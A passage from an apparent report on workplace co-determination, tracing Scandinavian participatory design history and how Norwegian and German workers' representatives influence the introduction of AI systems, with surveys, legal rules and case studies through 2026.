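They also criticise the return to working with whole organisations. In FIRE, a Norwegian project that began in 1992, researchers studied how to redesign a workplace's separate systems so that users would experience them as one. The researchers concluded that contracts should regulate systems development so that each affected group gets a voice. But seeking a compromise acceptable to everyone comes close to the consensus approach that the union researchers had attacked as manipulative, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig warn that designers who ignore politics can easily end up supporting management.

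They were less firm about conflict than the researchers of the 1970s. They found it hard to tell the socio-technical and collective resource approaches apart in practice, because every project inside an organisation had needed some cooperation from management. They also doubted that "workers" still formed one group, given high unemployment and the variety of employment contracts. These are fair points about the projects, but they weaken the case for siding with one occupation more than the case for a union inquiry independent of management, which could include several occupations.

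### Four levels of influence

Bjerknes and Bratteteig then distinguish four levels at which workers can influence computer systems. The table sets out what each level covers.

| Level | What workers may influence | Means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work situation | The programs people use in their own jobs | Taking part in development, or helping to select a product | Florence, cooperative prototyping |
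| Workplace | Shared systems and networks that determine which programs are possible | Methods that involve the whole organisation | FIRE |
| Between organisations | What suppliers offer, and standards for exchanging data | Lobbying, user groups, alliances of customers or unions | UTOPIA |
| Working life | Laws and other rules for all workplaces | Legislation and public institutions | The cooperation projects, the union projects of the 1970s |

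The invented warehouse from 1982 shows why one level is rarely enough. A picker who helps to design the stock system can make the screens quicker to use. The steward has to raise the question of whether managers may print a weekly list of items per worker, because it concerns the whole workplace. If every stock system on the market records the time of each withdrawal but not the reasons for a gap, only pressure on suppliers will change that. And the steward can demand a discussion only because an agreement between two national confederations gives stewards that right.

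Norwegian and Swedish law provided almost no rights at the level between organisations. Bjerknes and Bratteteig mention groups of customers that share a supplier, such as local authorities that buy from one software house. Such a group can ask for a change that the supplier would refuse a single employer. Managers and technical staff usually represent the customers in these groups, whereas in UTOPIA the unions dealt with the supplier directly.

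Bjerknes and Bratteteig conclude from this history that local action needs what they call a global strategy, meaning action on society's rules as well as in one workplace. National rules should give local groups a framework, and local experience should show national negotiators what to ask for. They think the cooperation projects and the metalworkers' project succeeded because they combined the two. In the metalworkers' case, the union movement turned experience like the clubs' into agreements that covered thousands of people who had no contact with researchers.

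Whether the strategy succeeded depends on the measure. Bjerknes and Bratteteig judge it by the laws and agreements that resulted, and these lasted. Gregory wrote in 2003 that they still governed Norwegian workers' rights over new technology. Kraft and Bansler judge it by what happened afterwards in the workplace. The strategy did well on the first measure and probably poorly on the second, at least in Denmark. The lesson about levels holds on either measure, because the Danish studies describe what happens when rules exist at the top but few local unions have the time, knowledge or interest to use them.

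### The methods travel without the unions

Techniques from the projects spread much further than the union strategy. Kyng reports that at a 1994 conference on human-computer interaction, Microsoft was keen to involve users early in design. Nokia was studying television viewers at home and trying out remote controls with mock-ups. Lotus and IBM were testing paper versions of their screens before settling what the programs would do. Kyng does not claim that these companies had copied UTOPIA, and places them at the opposite end of the field from the collective resource approach, but some of them had come to use mock-ups in the same way.

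In their 2018 retrospective *Participatory Design that Matters*, Bødker and Kyng write that the tools for designing together survived, while the idea of promoting democracy with a strong partner was largely forgotten. The first projects aimed to strengthen workers' influence and developed methods only because they needed them, whereas later projects often started from the methods.

The separation follows from the difference between the practical and the democratic reasons for participation. A company that tests a cardboard remote control learns about viewers and sells a better product, without needing a law, union or negotiation. An independent study group takes employees away from work on paid time and gives the company a better-informed opponent. Kyng's later project with Great Belt, an engineering enterprise, shows what the methods could do by themselves. Researchers and staff studied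 bottlenecks in the daily work and designed a system that linked documents while letting people keep their existing word processors and drawing programs. The system helped staff do their jobs, but the project did not address who makes decisions about those jobs.

Bødker and Kyng also describe a problem for designers, which is that participants in many recent projects regard participation as a tiresome addition to their work, unrelated to their own goals. Pedersen had analysed one project whose users lost interest, and looked for the explanation in how designers set up the process. Bødker and Kyng suggest more simply that the project had no goals that were really important to the users. Their suggestion matters to anyone trying to find out what workers value, because people who saw nothing come of their earlier answers may not bother to give careful ones again.

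By 2018 Kyng had come to share much of the critics' 1992 view, but they still differ about the cause. Bansler and Kraft held that unions and employers together resisted the original strategy, which pushed researchers towards design methods. Bødker and Kyng stress that the political side of the work gradually faded because unions became weaker. The dates suggest that weakness is not the whole explanation. The Danish studies describe reluctant unions between 1986 and 1990, when Kraft and Bansler put union membership in the Scandinavian private sector at about 90 per cent. Declining influence better fits the later period, when unemployment and new forms of employment had made unions more cautious about what to fight over.

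### A label for computer screens

Bødker and Kyng name one important exception to the unions' retreat from technical alternatives. TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, began to certify computer screens. The label became so common that people often forgot its connection to a union's strategy.

Certification let TCO influence manufacturers without becoming one. A certifying body publishes requirements, and makers who want its label have to build products that meet them. The makers pay for the development and take the commercial risk. TIPS, by contrast, depended on a single publisher's capital. UTOPIA's printed requirements were more like the label, and they too lasted longer than the product.

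The label also required much less of employers. To benefit from TIPS as the printers had intended, a newspaper had to change who did which work, which *Aftonbladet* refused to do. An office could buy a certified screen without reorganising its work. The buyer only had to agree with TCO that a better screen was worth having, and employees got the same screen whether or not their workplace had a steward. These differences probably explain most of the contrast, though the market for screens was also far larger than the market for newspaper systems.

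The same features limit what a label can do. A label works for properties of a product that stay the same wherever it is used. It could not have covered the overtime that the Norwegian metalworkers predicted, because that depended on how their factory ran.

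## 2018 to 2026: Nordic rights applied to algorithms and AI

Nordic workers still depend on their stewards, and on agreements and laws that go back to the 1970s, for protection against harm from how a particular workplace uses a system. The Norwegian rules have changed little since 1982, although they now also cover software that scores employees, writes text and carries out whole tasks.

### What the Norwegian rules require today

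The data agreement is now Supplementary Agreement IV to the Basic Agreement. Fellesforbundet's *Hovedavtalen*, a set of slides from the union that absorbed the metalworkers in 1988, goes through it clause by clause. The agreement keeps the main rights of 1982, including the data steward, the documentation, the outside experts and the purpose clause. If stewards do their union work on the employer's computers, the firm must have a system that keeps management from reading their files. The slides are subtitled "Hidden treasures", so the union evidently doubted that all its stewards knew about these rights.

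The agreement's scope is still as wide as it was in 1982, so it covers AI without having to name it. An employer who buys a program that drafts replies to customers has the same duties as the wholesaler who bought a stock system that year.

The 2005 Working Environment Act repeats section 12 of the old Act almost word for word in its section 4-2, including the duties to inform, train and involve employees. Chapter 9 adds rules on control measures, which include most monitoring of staff. The employer needs an objective reason for a measure and must discuss it with the stewards as early as possible, and again before any significant change. Employer and stewards must also regularly evaluate whether the measure is still needed. Chapter 9 goes further than the data agreement, but it covers only control measures, so it would not apply to a program that plans home-care visits without monitoring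 the carers.

Some Norwegian sector agreements, according to Lloyd and Payne (2025) in *Digitalisation, unions and 'country-effect'*, give the union a veto over the monitoring of employees, which is co-determination in the strict sense.

The Basic Agreement of 2022 to 2025 came up for renewal just as AI was spreading. NHO reported that 55 per cent of firms said they used AI in 2025, up from 24 per cent in 2023. LO and NHO's *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025) records that in November 2025 the two sides added innovation, the environment and climate to the clause on employees' influence, for the period to the end of 2029. They agreed nothing about AI and left Supplementary Agreement IV unchanged. They may have thought its general wording was enough, which is a defensible view, but that wording doesn't help stewards who don't use it.

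The same protocol does address one problem that affects AI. LO and NHO set up a committee on corporate groups because stewards should be able to meet management at the level where it makes decisions. The Working Environment Act has had rules on information and discussion in groups since January 2024, and the committee has until the end of 2026 to work out how the two sets of rules fit together. If a parent company chooses one AI assistant for all its subsidiaries, a local steward may be consulting a manager who had no say in the choice either.

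Other Norwegian agreements have more specific provisions. The engineers' agreement between NHO and NITO, *Hovedavtale mellom NHO NITO, 2026-2029* (2026), has separate chapters on monitoring and on the use of technology in the firm. The settlement between the employers' association Spekter and the union group YS Spekter, *Protokoll fra de innledende forhandlingene om overenskomstrevisjon 2024* (2024), has a section on AI that starts from the large productivity gains both sides expect.

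### The Norwegian AI agreement of October 2026

Telenor's joint declaration *Ansvarlig bruk av kunstig intelligens i arbeidslivet* (2019) called for the authorities, unions and employers to cooperate closely on AI, both nationally and locally. The Norwegian government did this at the national level on 2 October 2026, when it signed an AI agreement with eight main organisations of employers and employees, including LO and NHO.

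Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026) describes an agreement that runs to the end of 2029. The parties will work together on productivity and skills, on preventing exclusion and worse working conditions, and on sharing experience. A coordination group that includes government agencies and research institutions will oversee the work, and the digitalisation ministry will lead it. Bevanger's *Tripartite "superpower" to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life* (2026) reports that employers are to introduce AI in line with the Working Environment Act and existing arrangements for participation.

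The agreement builds on the stewards' existing rights and does not seem to add new ones. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale* calls it a letter of intent, so a steward whose employer ignores it would presumably still have to rely on the Basic Agreement and the Act. Håbrekke (2026) reported the signing in the union press under the headline *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg* ("The rules of Norwegian working life must apply to the tech giants too"), but the tech giants did not sign the agreement.

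Bevanger reports that no other Nordic country is planning a national agreement of this kind. Danish and Swedish unions use existing laws and collective agreements, agreements for single sectors or companies, and the EU's AI Act. Norway is not an EU member and did not help pass the Act. Swedish employers and unions have mostly dealt with AI under existing agreements, including transition agreements, which help people who lose their jobs to retrain. The Swedish government presented a national AI strategy in February 2026.

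Swedish unions argue that AI tools change how employers manage, organise and monitor work, and so are more than technical upgrades. Under the Codetermination Act, employers must negotiate with unions before making a change only if the change is major. If a new AI tool counts as just an upgrade, the employer may not have to negotiate before introducing it.

### Food factories in Norway and Britain

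Lloyd and Payne's study of food and drink plants in Norway and Britain is a good test of how much the Norwegian rights achieve, because British unions have no statutory right to be consulted about technology unless redundancies are involved. Between 2021 and 2023 they held 23 online interviews with stewards and officials of two unions, NNN in Norway and Unite in Britain. They chose five plants in each country that had brought in digital technology, mainly robots and digital control and monitoring systems. Both groups included plants with strong and weak union clubs. They judged strength by membership, the number of active stewards, pay and conditions, and the stewards' own assessment.

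The weak Norwegian clubs should have had more say than the strong British ones if the unions' influence came mostly from national rights, and less if it came mostly from local strength.

| Plants | Union members | Say over new equipment | Monitoring of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, strong clubs (3) | 90% | Early information, and a part in decisions on what to buy | Stopped cameras at one plant and individual monitoring at another |
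| Norway, weak clubs (2) | 60–65% | Usually told too late | No cameras watching workers, but one new system could track individuals |
| Britain, strong clubs (3) | 80% | Told after the purchase, or no discussion | Limited cameras and blocked the use of some personal data |
| Britain, weak clubs (2) | 50–60% | Little or none | Removed listening devices at one plant and stopped cameras in its toilets |

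Neither prediction held. The weak Norwegian clubs and the strong British clubs both had little influence over which technology their employers bought. Stewards had an early say only where a strong club could also rely on national rights.

At two of the strong Norwegian plants, a proposal to invest led to a steering group of managers, the senior steward and a working environment representative. The group might visit suppliers and took part in the decision. After the purchase, working groups that included employees handled staffing and training. At the third plant, the steward used a seat on the company board to stop projects early. These arrangements did not prevent most job losses. One factory had shrunk from 1,500 employees to fewer than 200 in 25 years, though the union won retraining and above-average pay for those who stayed.

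Managers at the weak Norwegian plants held the monthly meetings that the Basic Agreement requires, but used them to announce what was coming. The steward at a cheese factory wanted to contribute early, "but then they have bought it and it just arrives". At a fish-processing plant about to get new machines, the union club still did not have the drawings that the rules entitled it to. Lloyd and Payne found no evidence that either club had used the formal procedures for making management comply.

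Monitoring was handled differently. The steward at the fish plant said that management could not use the cameras over the production line to watch workers, because Norwegian law did not allow it. Such a ban gives some protection even where the union club is weak, since a manager can know about it without a steward's help, whereas a right to take part in a decision does little unless somebody insists on it at the right moment. But bans also need enforcing. When the cheese factory installed a system that could collect data on individuals, the steward chose to wait and hear what colleagues thought of it.

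The strong British clubs could apply pressure in a way the Norwegian clubs could not. At one food factory, the union defeated an individual performance system with an overtime ban and a vote to strike. In Norway, the peace obligation would normally have ruled out such a strike. Norwegian clubs rely largely on their rights to information and discussion instead, so a club that does not use them has little other means of pressure.

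The study has some weaknesses. Lloyd and Payne spoke only to union people, and union officials helped to choose the plants. The weak Norwegian clubs also faced unusual conditions. The cheese factory belonged to a private equity firm with no tradition of working with unions. At the fish plant, 80 per cent of the workforce were migrants and about a fifth of the workers left each year. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of a weak club from that of an unwilling employer. Lloyd and Payne did discuss their findings with NNN officials and about 30 Unite stewards, who said these generally matched their experience.

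### How many workplaces use the rights

Huseby and Trygstad (2026), in *Styrke i krevende tider*, give a better idea of how common strong clubs are than the ten plants can. They surveyed stewards in three unions in the Norwegian LO in 2023, interviewed 22 stewards and managers, and compared the results with a similar survey from 2015. In 2023, 54 per cent of stewards had both formal meetings and informal talks with the manager at their level, up from 42 per cent in 2015. Another 23 per cent never or hardly ever had either. In retail that share was 39 per cent.

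This measure is generous, because Huseby and Trygstad counted anyone who met management at least every six months, while the Basic Agreement calls for monthly meetings unless the parties agree otherwise. Fellesforbundet's figures from its company visits in 2018 are closer to that rule, and they show that only 26 per cent of the clubs met management monthly, while 39 per cent met management very rarely.

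Representation is weakest at the top of corporate groups, where 17 per cent of stewards whose firms belonged to a group reported a joint committee, down from 26 per cent in 2015. Only 31 per cent of stewards in firms with at least 100 employees reported the joint works committee that the Basic Agreement makes compulsory. Huseby and Trygstad's figures on workplace bodies do not cover data stewards, so it is hard to say how many workplaces have one. Data stewards are probably rare, since they are optional and even compulsory committees are often missing.

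The survey also makes the situation look better than it is, because workplaces without a steward could not answer. About half of Norwegian employees belong to a union. Where there are stewards, practice varies widely. Norsk Arbeidsmandsforbund's *Det kan slå begge veier* (2023), based on 18 interviews with the union's stewards, sorts local cooperation into four types that range from traditional to crumbling.

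There is less evidence on AI itself. In a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, a confederation of unions for graduates, one in four people with higher education said that employers were not involving union representatives when they introduced AI. Many employees don't know what their steward discusses with management, so this doesn't mean that three in four workplaces do involve union representatives. In Fafo's *Forskerforbundets tillitsvalgtbarometer 2025* (2025), a survey of stewards in the researchers' union, two in three said their workplace had begun to use AI in the previous two years.

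Havtil (2026), Norway's offshore safety regulator, asked companies and unions what they were doing to strengthen workers' participation in AI. Three organisations replied. Havtil concluded that companies had done little to work out how to meet the participation requirements, and its inspections had found no clear improvement across the industry. Unions are strong in this sector and an unsafe system can kill people, so slow progress there is a bad sign for other sectors.

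### Stewards who don't know what systems there are

Kuldova and Rudningen explain part of the difficulty in *Algorithmic Governance and Co-determination in Norway* (2024), whose title uses "co-determination" in the loose Norwegian sense. They studied two heavily digitised sectors, finance and news media, through interviews, focus groups, documents and fieldwork. The employees in these sectors were white-collar workers with standard jobs, and one might expect them to do well under the Norwegian rules.

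Kuldova and Rudningen found that stewards often did not know which systems their employer had or how managers used them. Firms run many programs from large technology companies, and these programs exchange data with each other and with third-party services. This makes it very hard to tell what data the employer collects about staff and who is responsible for the result. Managers often had little or no influence over how the systems were designed either.

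The stewards also gave the subject low priority. They spent most of their time on pay, working hours, layoffs and conflicts with management, much as the Danish unions of the 1980s had done. Many people saw the new systems as tools that management could buy as it liked, rather than as a reorganisation of work in which employees should have a say. During the pandemic, employers quickly brought in software for monitoring and remote work, and unions began to discuss it, but employees have since grown used to it and seldom question it.

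Kuldova and Rudningen also argue that the employer's data can discredit what workers know. Bank advisers used to know their clients personally. Now they see most clients as a calculated credit rating and have less room for judgment. Managers, in turn, see the advisers as figures on a screen. When a steward says that a branch has become a worse place to work, management can answer with statistics that the steward did not choose and may not be able to check. Anyone who tries to find out what workers value will face the same problem, because it is hard to weigh experience against statistics.

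The Finance Sector Union of Norway has done better, making company agreements on performance management and data use standard practice. Its stewards rely on these agreements to stop employers from using statistics in ways the stewards consider unacceptable. The agreements can be difficult to enforce, and they do not cover cybersecurity, where employers collect very detailed data on staff in the name of preventing fraud and leaks.

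The Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a centre-left political foundation, published the report, and Kuldova and Rudningen clearly side with the unions. Interviews in two sectors cannot show how often stewards don't know about a program their employer uses. But such ignorance is easy to recognise and hard to make up, and it undermines their other rights, because a data steward who doesn't know that a program exists cannot ask for its documentation.

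### Training members to make demands

Unions have responded partly with checklists. In *Kunstig intelligens og medbestemmelse*, Frivold (2026) gave stewards in the defence branch of a civil service union a list of things to settle before an employer introduces AI. These include what the AI is for, which laws apply, what it will cost to run safely, what training people need and in which areas the employer should not use AI at all. The Why Not Lab's *Samstyring av KI på arbeidsplassen*, a guide for stewards and employers, has 27 questions under eight themes and starts with procurement and supplier contracts.

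Participatory design researchers have also gone back to working with unions. *Enacting Utopias* (2026), a paper for that year's Participatory Design Conference, describes workshops the researchers held with a union and 53 of its members. The workshops aimed to give members the skills, knowledge and confidence to make informed decisions about AI and put demands to employers who introduce it. The format combines an old idea from participatory design, that people should learn in order to develop their own workplace, with a newer one called enacting utopias. In enacting utopias, people from different sectors imagine a better arrangement together and learn by trying to bring it about.

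The approach is close to that of the Danish DUE courses, and it suits a technology that many members have barely discussed. The paper presents the workshop format and the idea of enacted utopias as its main contributions. These are modest results next to what the repair workers achieved at Örebro. The participants were also a small and probably interested group, 53 people from one union. Finding out whether the workshops change anything at work would require asking participants a year later what they had demanded and how their employers had answered.

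### One decision or many small ones

The 1982 rules assume that management decides once, after hearing the stewards, and that the system then stays the same until somebody wants a new use for it. The Danish studies had already found such decisions hard to identify, and AI often makes this harder. The invented example of the Norwegian insurer that uses an AI product to sort claims shows why.

If the product runs on another company's foundation model, the insurer's documents on it are likely to be a contract, a manual and some test results from the vendor. The data steward may see all of them, but none would show how the model treats a claim written in poor Norwegian. *Participatory AI* (2025), by researchers who want to apply the Scandinavian tradition to AI, describes current models as opaque, centralised and overly generic. Being generic sets them apart from UTOPIA's tools, which the printers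 could specify because they were for laying out newspaper pages.

The stewards can still ask the insurer to run a few hundred of last year's claims through the product and let the claims handlers compare the results with their own decisions. The stewards would learn more from this than from the documentation, and the insurer would probably want to know the results too. The insurer would have to take any fault in the model itself to the vendor, which is a good reason to begin with the supplier contract, as The Why Not Lab's guide does.

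Then the vendor replaces the underlying model. The insurer has bought nothing new, and the product still sorts claims, so the purpose clause does not apply. The handlers may notice only that urgent claims are ending up at the bottom of the pile more often. If the system also monitors staff, the Working Environment Act requires the insurer to discuss any significant change. Otherwise the stewards have to rely on the general duty to keep them informed, and the insurer itself may not know about the new version. A local agreement could fill this gap by requiring the insurer to get notice of new versions from the vendor, repeat the test on the same old claims, and meet the stewards every six months to review the errors.

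Meanwhile, some handlers have started using a chatbot on their own to summarise long letters. Management has made no decision that the stewards could have influenced, and may not know about the chatbot. The agreement covers the use of technology as well as its introduction, so a steward can ask for a discussion, but members who like the tool may not welcome the union raising it. Trouble tends to come later, when a manager notices that some people work faster and sets everyone's targets to match. A steward who has already asked colleagues which tools they use, and what goes wrong with them, would be much better prepared to discuss those targets.

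AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other programs, cause the most difficulty. The insurer might let an agent draft letters in March, request missing documents from customers in May and settle small claims by itself in September. Each extension may need only a change in the agent's permissions. If the insurer recorded the purpose as "claims handling", it can argue that all three uses fall within that purpose. Stewards would do better to insist on a list of the tasks the agent may perform and the decisions it may take alone. Under the purpose clause, the insurer would then have to discuss any proposed addition to the list with them.

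The effect on jobs can be just as gradual. The Basic Agreement's firmest rules cover dismissals, but an insurer that lets an AI agent settle small claims may not replace the handlers who leave. The stewards are entitled to discuss changes in employment at the monthly meeting. To do so, they have to notice that the unfilled jobs are connected to the change in the agent's permissions.

All this takes time, and about one in four of the stewards Huseby and Trygstad surveyed already said they had too little time for the role. Requiring employers to report all changes on fixed dates would therefore probably help stewards more than giving them another right to ask.

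## 2021 to 2026: co-determination and AI in Germany and the European Union

Norwegian employers must hear a union steward's objections to a new system but can still introduce it. In Germany, an elected works council can block many kinds of software until it agrees terms with the employer or an arbitration board sets them. Employees have this power only where they have elected a works council, and most small firms have none.

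### The right to withhold consent

A works council represents all the employees of a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. Its rights come from the Works Constitution Act. Section 87 lists the subjects on which the council has co-determination in the strict sense, including whether and how an employer may introduce "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation).

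The courts read the word "designed" broadly, so the rule covers more than devices built for monitoring, such as time clocks and cameras. Hornung and Lurtz (2018) explain in *Musterbetriebsvereinbarung zur Implementierung von Industrie 4.0* that settled case law requires only that a system be objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer plans to do with it. Most office software meets that test because it records who did what and when. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, applies the same test to AI. An AI assistant that stores each employee's questions will therefore usually need the council's consent, even if the employer bought it only to draft letters.

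In a statement to a parliamentary committee, Bitkom (2023), the association of the German digital industry, asked to limit co-determination to cases where an employer actually uses data to monitor behaviour or performance. Its complaint that a council can hold up a program nobody intends to use for surveillance is fair. But under Bitkom's rule, a council would have a say over a new use of stored data only if it found out about that use. The Norwegian purpose clause of 1982 has the same weakness.

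The council's rights over AI vary with what the employer wants to do:

| The employer's plan | The works council's right |
|---|---|
| Install software that can record what individuals do | Consent |
| Set performance-related pay rates | Consent |
| Set general criteria for assessing staff | Consent |
| Set guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including guidelines drafted with AI | Consent |
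| Change working procedures, including by using AI | Information and consultation |

Under these rules, an insurer that wants an AI agent to settle claims only has to consult the works council about the change in the work, but it needs the council's consent for the records the agent keeps on the claims handlers working alongside it. The council's strongest right therefore covers surveillance, while the handlers may care more about their jobs or how the agent treats customers.

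### How a deadlock ends

If the invented wholesaler of 1982 had been in Germany, its works council could have withheld consent before the firm installed the stock system, which recorded a personal code for every item picked. That would have been a year before the manager thought of printing a weekly list. If the talks had failed, either side could have gone to a conciliation committee, the Act's arbitration board.

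The employer and the works council each appoint the same number of members to the conciliation committee and must agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If the vote is tied, as is likely, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The committee must consider the interests of both the firm and its employees, and its award replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach. Either side can ask the labour court to overturn an award because the committee exceeded its powers, but only within two weeks.

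In the warehouse case, the committee would probably have allowed the stock system because the firm had a good reason for it. It could also have limited the codes to tracing mistakes and banned individual lists, terms the Norwegian steward could only ask for.

The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, overstates the council's right a little when it calls it a veto in a June 2026 toolkit for employers, because the committee can impose a system on an unwilling council. But the employer loses control over the terms and the timetable, and has to pay the committee's costs. An employer in a hurry therefore has a reason to settle, and may offer something the council could not otherwise demand, such as a promise that the new system will not lead to dismissals.

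The Act forbids industrial action between a works council and an employer, so arbitration takes the place of the threat of a strike. Works agreements also last longer than agreements under the Norwegian rules. Either side can usually end one with three months' notice, but on matters that the committee can decide, the old terms continue until the two sides make new ones.

The committee can also help once a system is in use. An employee who feels unfairly treated can complain, and the Act protects them from any disadvantage for doing so. If the council finds the complaint justified and the employer disagrees, the committee can decide, except where the complaint concerns a legal entitlement. So if a scheduling program kept giving one care worker the longest journeys, the council could take the worker's complaint to the committee.

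### Experts on AI

Germany's Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021 made it easier for works councils to bring in experts on AI, since few council members can assess an AI system themselves. Councils could already call in an expert at the employer's expense if they needed one, but the employer could dispute the need. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details. The Norwegian rule is weaker because it lets management refuse an outside expert altogether.

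The 2021 law also added AI to the council's rights on working procedures and selection guidelines. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Works Constitution Act now mentions AI in three places without defining it. Employers can therefore dispute whether a system counts as AI. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey of German companies, 22 per cent of council members in 2024 and 28 per cent in 2025 reported disagreement with management over what counts as AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that the cost of experts may be one reason for these disagreements. Only 16 per cent of councils had used the new right to an expert in 2024, and 17 per cent in 2025.

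### ChatGPT in Hamburg

A case in Hamburg shows a limit of the consent right. A global manufacturer of medical technology allowed its employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), use was voluntary, and employees had to open and pay for their own private accounts. The group works council asked the labour court for an interim injunction to ban use of the tools and make the company remove its guidance from the intranet.

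The court refused the council's request on 16 January 2024. It held that the guidelines dealt only with how employees do their work, which employers may regulate alone, and not with the rules of conduct on which a council has a say. SKW Schwarz reports that the duty to label AI-generated text did not change this. The council's right to a say over monitoring technology did not apply to ChatGPT either. According to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, this was because the company had not installed ChatGPT on its own equipment, and private accounts were not a device for monitoring staff. That right did cover the browser through which employees reached ChatGPT, but the council had already made an agreement on browsers.

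The ruling is narrow because it comes from a court of first instance deciding an urgent application and depends on the employees' use of private accounts. The lawyers Schulke and Papke write in *Germany: Does the Works Council Have a Say When Employees Use ChatGPT?* that a court would judge company accounts differently, and that the employer still has to inform the council about its plans to use AI.

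The result is odd for workers, because a company has to negotiate if it buys licences and keeps the records on its own systems, but not if it lets staff pay for their own accounts, even though its customers' data may be less safe that way. Private accounts do at least protect employees from their manager's monitoring.

### What works councils have obtained

The same law applies to all German works councils, so differences between them must have other causes. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026), published in *Work and Occupations*, compares how works councils in three German information and communications companies tried to influence AI tools, in order to find the conditions that help workers do so. Rego's earlier study, *Works councils and the digitalisation of manufacturing* (2021), suggests some of these conditions. It found in four case studies that the outcome depended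 on the council's own resources and on how willing management was to involve it.

Deutsche Telekom is the best-known case in which both conditions seem to have been favourable. Since 2016 its group works council and management have signed several agreements on digital technology, including AI. They have also drawn up an AI manifesto to guide decisions on new systems, a digital roadmap, and a more flexible type of agreement for software that keeps changing. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents the company as evidence that strong bargaining rights and strict data protection can benefit both sides. However, as a large former state monopoly with well-resourced worker representatives, Telekom is unusually well placed to achieve such gains. A three-person council in a firm of 50 could hardly maintain a manifesto and a roadmap.

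A comparison with Norway suggests that worker representatives can also protect employees without a right to withhold consent. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady studied call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway, which used algorithms to monitor staff and automate management decisions. Worker representatives protected employees' privacy at both companies but drew on different sources of power. Because the study covers only one company in each country, it cannot show which source is more reliable. The result is consistent with Lloyd and Payne's finding that strong union clubs in Norwegian food factories stopped cameras and individual monitoring without a general right to block them.

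### How often councils take part

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026) has the best figures on ordinary companies. They surveyed managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with a works council and at least 50 employees. They also interviewed council members, mostly the chairs, at 224 of these companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

In 2025, 53 per cent of the councils took part in introducing new technology and 44 per cent in monitoring its use, but only 35 per cent had a part in planning it. The study describes two worlds of co-determination. In about half the companies, management involved the council regularly, while in the other half councils had to fight repeatedly even for rights that the law guarantees. This is sobering because the councils in both halves had the same power to withhold consent. Like the Norwegian stewards, councils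 have to know about a system and be ready to insist on their rights.

Councils were learning quickly, however:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council members with enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Council members with enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| Councils that had done nothing to build up knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
| Companies with a specific agreement on AI | 4 | 31 |

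Some of the change could come from surveying different companies, but the number with an AI agreement also rose among the 160 that took part in both years, from 2 to 12. The figures do not show what the agreements contain or whether companies follow them. But council members reported less access to outside advice on AI than in the earlier survey.

In 2025, 45 per cent of the surveyed councils had talked to employees about AI while working on a particular software project, and 33 per cent had discussed it at their own meetings. Employees helped plan new technology at 32 per cent of companies, close to the figure for councils. Companies that involved one group tended to involve the other, so an employer who leaves out the council is probably not asking the workforce directly either.

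Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also found that employees accept AI more readily where the council and workforce take part. Participation may not be the cause, since managers whom employees already trust may both consult more and meet less resistance. Every company in the survey had a works council, so the survey cannot measure the effect of having one.

International surveys have similar limits. Cazes, writing for the OECD, reports that among European companies that adopted technologies with AI components, those with some form of worker representation offered better working conditions. A 2022 OECD survey of workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries linked consultation to better performance and working conditions. Both surveys recorded a single point in time, so they can show that good conditions and consultation occur together, but not which came first.

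### Do these rights slow adoption?

*AI on the Workplace*, an early draft by Domadenik Muren and Končan whose numbers may change, tests whether councils that can insist on arbitration delay AI, as an employer might expect. It uses the 2022 OECD survey of 5,334 workers. In five of the seven countries, workers whose employers consulted employees were more likely to say that their company used AI. The link was strongest in Germany and absent in France and Ireland. Union representation was also associated with more AI use in five countries, but not in Britain or the United States.

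This is weak evidence that consultation speeds adoption, because a company with no plans for AI has little to consult about. The studies Domadenik Muren and Končan review also disagree. Across OECD countries, Onorato found fewer robots where more workers belonged to unions. Belloc, Burdin and Landini found more AI in European workplaces with worker representation. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, using German data, found that workplaces with councils had less digital technology overall, but more of it where the work was physically demanding. This suggests that councils help choose which technology is adopted and welcome machines that reduce physical strain.

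The strongest evidence on the effects of works councils comes from research on robots. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) links administrative records on individual German employees to data on robot adoption in their plants. It follows people who worked there before the robots arrived and compares them with similar workers elsewhere, separately for plants with and without a works council. In plants with a council, these workers were less likely to lose or leave their jobs, especially when replacements were hard to find. *Technologisation*, a summary from ZEW, the research institute that published the study, adds that productivity also rose more in these plants. Schlenker, one of the researchers, attributes this to better choices of robot and better training.

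The design is better than a one-off survey because it compares people's outcomes over time. Plants with councils may still differ in other ways that affect how they automate. The data also cover only 2015 to 2018, and a robot arm is installed once and stays visible, unlike software that changes with each update. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project running from November 2025 to September 2028, will combine company records with new employer surveys to study how German works councils affect the kind of AI that firms adopt. The question is largely unstudied, according to the project.

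Nobody has yet shown that consent rights hold back AI adoption by much. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, the share of companies using at least one AI application rose from 50 to 62 per cent in a year, although all the companies had works councils that could have objected.

### What EU law adds

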